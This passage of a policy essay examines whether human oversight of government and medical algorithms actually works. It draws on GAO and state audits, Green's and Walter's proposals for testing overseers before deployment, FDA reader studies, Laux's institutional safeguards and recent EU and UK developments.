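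The city's enforcement has been weak. The department responsible enforces the law largely in response to complaints, and a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found that it had received two in about two years. One reason may be that people couldn't reach it, since three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools did not get through to the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Those cases are unproven, but the size of the gap suggests that the department's checks missed a good deal.

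Even with perfect enforcement, someone would have to determine how much weight managers actually give a score. An auditor could do this by having the employer hide the score from managers in a random share of applications, just as an agency can hide an algorithm's output from its staff.

### A public auditor looks at the users

National audit offices can demand records that an employer would never show to a student investigator, but they do not always use this power to examine the people overseeing algorithms. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six fell short of basic requirements. Its criteria covered governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics, most of which concern the system and its management more than what caseworkers do with an output.

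An American audit came closer to examining what overseers do. GAO's 2023 report *Facial Recognition Services* examined how seven federal law enforcement agencies used commercial services that compare a photograph with a large collection of faces and return possible matches. An investigator, as the overseer, then has to judge whether a match is the right person. All seven agencies began using the services without requiring any training in facial recognition. The agencies with records had made about 63,000 searches, about 60,000 of them while they had no training requirement.

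GAO found that FBI officials had told others within the bureau that certain staff had to be trained before using one of the services. In practice, the bureau only recommended the training. Of the 196 staff who had used the service, ten had completed it.

An auditor who completed a checklist from the officials' account would have recorded that training was compulsory. GAO showed otherwise by comparing the list of people with access to the list of people who had finished the course. This comparison was easy and required no experiment, and it established that most of these overseers lacked the preparation their own agency considered desirable. It could not show how many false matches they accepted, or whether the ten trained staff accepted fewer. To find out, an auditor would have to give both groups the same searches, including some in which the person was not in the collection, and count how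 often each group picked someone anyway.

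## Whether rules should demand evidence before relying on oversight

By the time GAO examined training in facial recognition, federal agencies had already made about 60,000 searches without requiring any. A rule could instead make an agency show that its overseers can do the job before they start. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. The law permits a risky algorithm because a person will oversee it.
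2. Human oversight has a poor record, and a safeguard with a poor record should count as ineffective until someone shows that it works.
3. An agency can test the effect of oversight before it adopts the algorithm.
4. The result of the test is a good enough guide to what will happen in practice.

If all four are true, the law should require the test, because otherwise it accepts a risk in return for a protection that may not exist. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine gives an example. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in such an accident. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. A simulator test could have shown how many operators were still watching the road after 20 minutes.

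### Green's two stages

Green would place the burden of proof on government agencies, at least for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage of this proposal, the agency writes a report to justify using the algorithm. The report must explain whether the algorithm belongs in the decision and, if so, how staff will work with it.

"Red lines" rule out some uses from the start. Green cites facial recognition and predictive policing, which many scholars and communities consider unjust however accurate they are. For other uses, the agency considers how much *discretion* the decision needs and how *trustworthy* the algorithm is. Discretion means judgement about an individual case that nobody can write down as a rule in advance. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, predicts something that can be measured properly, and is open to inspection. The higher the stakes,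 the stronger the tests have to be. Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a table.

| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide. The algorithm plays a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision. | People decide. The algorithm plays a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit. |

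A well-tested program could calculate a pension from a record of contributions, because the task needs little discretion. Deciding whether to remove a child from home needs a lot, so an agency would have to justify using even a good algorithm. The table has no cut-offs, and Green describes its cells as the ends of a spectrum, so an agency could argue about where its decision belongs. A company selling a bail algorithm might say that bail is a matter of predicting who will offend, while a defence lawyer would say that the judge has to weigh that risk against the harm of jail.

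The agency may then have people work with an algorithm only if it has experimental evidence that the algorithm improves their decisions and that they can oversee it.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before using a surveillance technology, city departments there must report on its uses and impacts, discuss the report at an open meeting, and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, the model is the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed regulation, invites comments, and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has explained this.

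The procedure would also change who takes the blame. If an agency's leaders adopt a flawed algorithm with no evidence that staff can oversee it, Green thinks those leaders should not be able to blame a caseworker for missing an error.

### Walter's test before sale

Walter made a similar proposal for the AI Act while it was still a draft. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Walter would add a compulsory test of whether people can judge the quality of the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. Where possible, the test should also show whether feedback on past decisions helps them. In the version published in The Parliament Magazine, Walter asks specifically for randomised controlled trials.

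For most uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. If the rules required a test of human oversight, a company would therefore design, run and mark the test that decides whether it can sell its product. A pass would be more believable if an independent tester ran the test, or at least if the company registered the test publicly before starting it.

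It is also unclear what should happen if oversight fails a test. Walter's brief says nobody should then rely on oversight, and the Act should limit or prohibit it. The Parliament Magazine's version says that if oversight cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. These remedies can have opposite effects. In the earlier hospital example, doctors with the tool made five more errors in 1,000 cases than the tool alone. Removing the doctor would prevent those five errors, while removing the tool would add 95.

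A law that requires a test of human oversight also has to say what happens if the oversight fails. If the algorithm is safe enough to work alone, the human overseer can be removed. If it was allowed only because a person would catch its mistakes, that reason no longer holds, and the provider has to redesign the arrangement or withdraw the system. Green rejects both abandoning human oversight altogether and banning algorithms in general, although Walter describes Green as wanting to abandon oversight.

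### Oversight for reasons other than accuracy

One objection to the first premise is that lawmakers may want a person involved for purposes other than catching errors, such as taking responsibility for a decision. Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the British government, cites work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues on these different roles in the blog post *Human rights in the loop*. Laux (2023) writes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that the EU also wants to build trust in AI so that people will use it.

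This objection limits the argument but does not defeat it. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to reduce risks, so it is fair to ask whether overseers reduce them. Trust is not a separate justification because, as Laux points out, trust is misplaced if oversight does not work. A rule that requires a human hearing out of respect for the claimant can be justified without counting errors, but lawmakers then can't also cite the hearing as a reason to accept an algorithm that makes many mistakes.

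### Who should bear the burden of proof

The second premise puts the new arrangement at a disadvantage, because nobody tested the judges and caseworkers who used to decide alone. Delaying a useful tool also does harm. If the hospital sees 1,000 cases a month, six months without the tool mean 570 extra errors.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how likely the tool is to do harm and how long the harm would last. Suppose the hospital is planning for the next five years. The tool will probably prevent 95 errors a month, but there is some chance that it will instead add 50 a month because doctors follow its mistakes. If nobody would ever notice the harm, a six-month trial that gives the right answer is worthwhile when that chance is above about 16%. If routine monitoring would reveal the harm within a year, the chance must be above about 49%.

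The case for testing first is therefore strongest where failures stay hidden, as they do when a court detains someone who would not have offended. It is weaker where mistakes are quickly noticed and easily reversed. An agency can also reduce the drawbacks of waiting by giving the tool to a random half of its staff during the trial. This would also show how well staff decide without the tool, so the complaint that nobody tested the old arrangement is partly a reason to run the trial.

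Laux doubts this premise for a different reason. The evidence on automation bias is still disputed, and Laux thinks it is not yet possible to say in general whether overseers are reliable. The Allegheny County workers, who overrode many wrong scores, did better than we would expect if we presumed that oversight always fails. But Laux concludes that researchers need to investigate each use separately, which still requires testing.

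### Medical devices: testing the doctor with the machine

Medical regulators have long asked for evidence about people and machines together, which supports the third premise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell medical devices, including software that points out suspicious areas on scans. Its 2012 guidance on such software describes a *reader study*, usually of a type called multi-reader, multi-case:

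1. The manufacturer collects stored scans for which biopsies, later records or a panel of experts have established the right answer.
2. It recruits doctors like those who will use the software.
3. Every doctor reads every scan twice, once with the software and once without. The two readings are weeks apart, so that doctors are less likely to remember the scans.
4. The analysis compares the doctors' accuracy with and without the software. It allows for chance differences between doctors as well as between scans, because the result has to apply to other doctors and other patients.

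In 2018, the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, software that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays. Its manufacturer had submitted a study in which 24 clinicians reviewed 200 patients' cases and detected fractures more accurately with the software than without it. A study of that size yields 9,600 readings if every clinician reads every case with and without the software. This design is efficient because each clinician serves as their own comparison and each case is read 48 times.

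Several things made such studies feasible. Hospitals keep old scans for which the correct diagnosis is often known, and reading them for a study doesn't affect any patient's treatment. A company can spread the cost over sales to many hospitals, and has a strong reason to pay because the FDA can keep its product off the market. A benefits agency may have old files with known answers, but a child welfare office often can't say what the right decision was. An agency that builds its own algorithm also has no other customers to share the cost.

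The reader study tests whether the software helps doctors, since it compares their performance with and without it. OsteoDetect's manufacturer also tested the software alone, but on a separate set of 1,000 images, so comparing the two results would not show whether doctors using the software did better than the software alone. Running the software alone on the same 200 cases would show whether the doctors' oversight improved the results, at almost no extra cost. A law that copied the medical model should require both comparisons.

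The FDA also expects *usability validation* for devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. People who resemble the intended users carry out the critical tasks with the finished device in realistic conditions, and the manufacturer investigates every mistake and near miss. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. Even if all 15 succeed, up to 18% of users could still fail, by the formula for planted errors, so the test cannot establish a low failure rate. It can reveal problems such as a confusing screen or an alarm that nobody hears, and an organisation that could not afford a trial could still run it.

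The FDA precedent also gives good reason to keep checking a device after approval. The FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and American clinics widely adopted such software. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues later compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without it, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). Radiologists were no more accurate with the software, though the comparison was not randomised. The FDA also does not ask for a reader study of every AI device, and for some it accepts tests of the software alone.

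### Small offices and changing systems

A randomised trial can need thousands of cases in each arm, more than a small town may decide in several years. If the law required everyone to run a full trial, small bodies might give up on useful tools, or only large companies might be able to sell them.

Testing is less of a burden if the provider or a national agency runs one large trial and each office runs only a short check. Suppose that overseers in the trial caught 70% of the algorithm's errors. A local office could plant 20 errors among its cases and require its staff to catch at least ten. A team as good as the one in the trial would fail less than 2% of the time, and a team that catches only 20% of errors would pass less than 1% of the time. The check would often miss smaller problems, because a team that catches half the errors would pass more often than not, and it would provide little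 information about false alarms. But it would identify an office where oversight has largely failed, which the large trial could not do.

Sharing a trial makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because the office may differ from the trial in its staff, cases or workload. The local check partly addresses this. Changes to the algorithm are a more serious problem, because if a provider updates a system every month, the results of a six-month trial will always apply to a version no longer in use.

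Since 2022, American law has let medical device manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their applications to the FDA, setting out what they will change and how they will test each new version. Changes within the approved plan do not need a new application. An oversight rule could handle updates the same way, requiring a short test with planted errors after small updates and a new trial after large ones.

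Some systems may change too fast even for this. Their providers could keep one version fixed for high-stakes uses. If they can't, lawmakers have no evidence that a person will catch the system's mistakes, which is a reason to doubt whether it is ready for such uses.

### Designing institutions for overseers who fail

Laux accepts much of Green's proposal but wants institutions to be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, even if they did well in a test. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust of officials, with regular elections, divided powers and court review of decisions.

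Overseers can fail because they lack skill or have the wrong incentives. Laux considers both problems in people who shape a decision as it is made, such as a judge given a risk score, and in people who correct it later, such as an auditor. Laux proposes six principles to address these problems: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

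Green's demand for evidence falls under justification. Periodical mandates would rotate auditors so they don't become too friendly with a company that might hire them again. But an auditor who moves on too soon never learns the system well, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. Limiting an institution's powers means, for example, that people who review decisions afterwards check those who made them.

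Having several people decide, as a jury does, protects against one careless or corrupt overseer. Laux notes that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches may serve this purpose, but that two people are usually too few to improve judgement by pooling their views. Adding a third reviewer helps in the hospital example. If three doctors review each output independently and the majority decides, they correct about 35 of the tool's 100 errors and spoil about seven of its 900 right answers. That leaves roughly 71 errors, compared with 86 when two doctors must agree and 124 when either can override the tool. The gain would be smaller if the doctors tended to make the same mistakes, and three reviews take three times as much work as one. Laux also warns that group discussion can amplify members' errors.

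This approach is most useful where a test can't show whether oversight works. People can easily agree to measure safety by deaths and injuries, but they disagree about what a fair outcome is, so Laux doubts that an agency can show as clearly that overseers protect fundamental rights. A written justification could give a false impression of certainty. Rotation, appeals and independent review still offer some protection when people can't agree on a measure.

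Institutional safeguards do not replace evidence where evidence is available. Like individual overseers, they can fail, as the second doctor with the power to override the tool did, and agencies can test many of them with the same methods.

### When oversight works but the system is unjust

Green sees a danger even in oversight that passes every test. Suppose the police use an algorithm to decide which streets to patrol, and officers reliably discard its wrong predictions. The patrols become more accurate, but residents who objected to constant surveillance still live under it. The police can also point to a successful test, which makes it harder for critics to argue that nobody should use the system.

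A test can show whether overseers correct a system's mistakes, but not whether the system's purpose is acceptable. Green's procedure therefore begins with red lines and ends with public approval. Walter's proposal deals only with the first question and leaves the second to the AI Act's list of prohibited uses, a list Green considered minimal in the Act's 2021 draft. If lawmakers adopted the test alone, they would need another way to refuse a system that works as intended but has an unacceptable purpose.

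### What lawmakers have done since 2022

The EU did not adopt Walter's compulsory test. According to Laux, the European Parliament proposed during the negotiations that overseers should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase the risks or harm its performance. This exception would at least have acknowledged in law that a person can make things worse, but the final list of what overseers must be able to do does not include it.

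In 2023, Laux thought that reading a duty to test oversight into the Commission's draft would go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier later argued that the word "effectively" sets a legal standard. That reading comes closer to such a duty, though no provider has to comply before December 2027. The draft European standard, which has a clause on testing for automation bias, may eventually make the duty more specific.

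The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI law under which systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Developers and users would both have to investigate the risks, in proportion to their role. A public consultation would settle which uses to ban outright. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings.

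British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block unacceptable ones, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee also says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick reports that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on that view.

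Prior approval would give Britain a regulator that can refuse a product until it sees the evidence, which is the kind of institution that makes medical reader studies possible. But the announcement does not require overseers to be tested before a product is approved. The regulator could ask applicants how many errors their reviewers catch, or it could accept a description of the reviewers' training and authority.

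The government has not committed to any of this. In a letter to another committee in September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said only that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government had two months to respond to the human rights report, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "pre-release safety evidence" among the gaps in British regulation, but its subject was the safety of the most advanced AI models, not the people who oversee algorithms in courts or benefits offices.

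Green wrote in 2022 that "no policies require pre-deployment evaluations of human-algorithm collaborations". This was too broad even then, because the FDA was asking for reader studies of some medical software. But it still seems true of general rules on government algorithms, which were Green's subject. Canada's directive, the American memorandum and Article 27 of the AI Act all require some form of assessment, but none makes an agency show before adoption that its overseers prevent more harm than they cause. Only a new survey as wide as Green's could rule out an exception in a smaller jurisdiction. Among the major laws, the most likely exception is Article 14 of the AI Act, if courts decide that a provider can't call oversight effective without having tested it.
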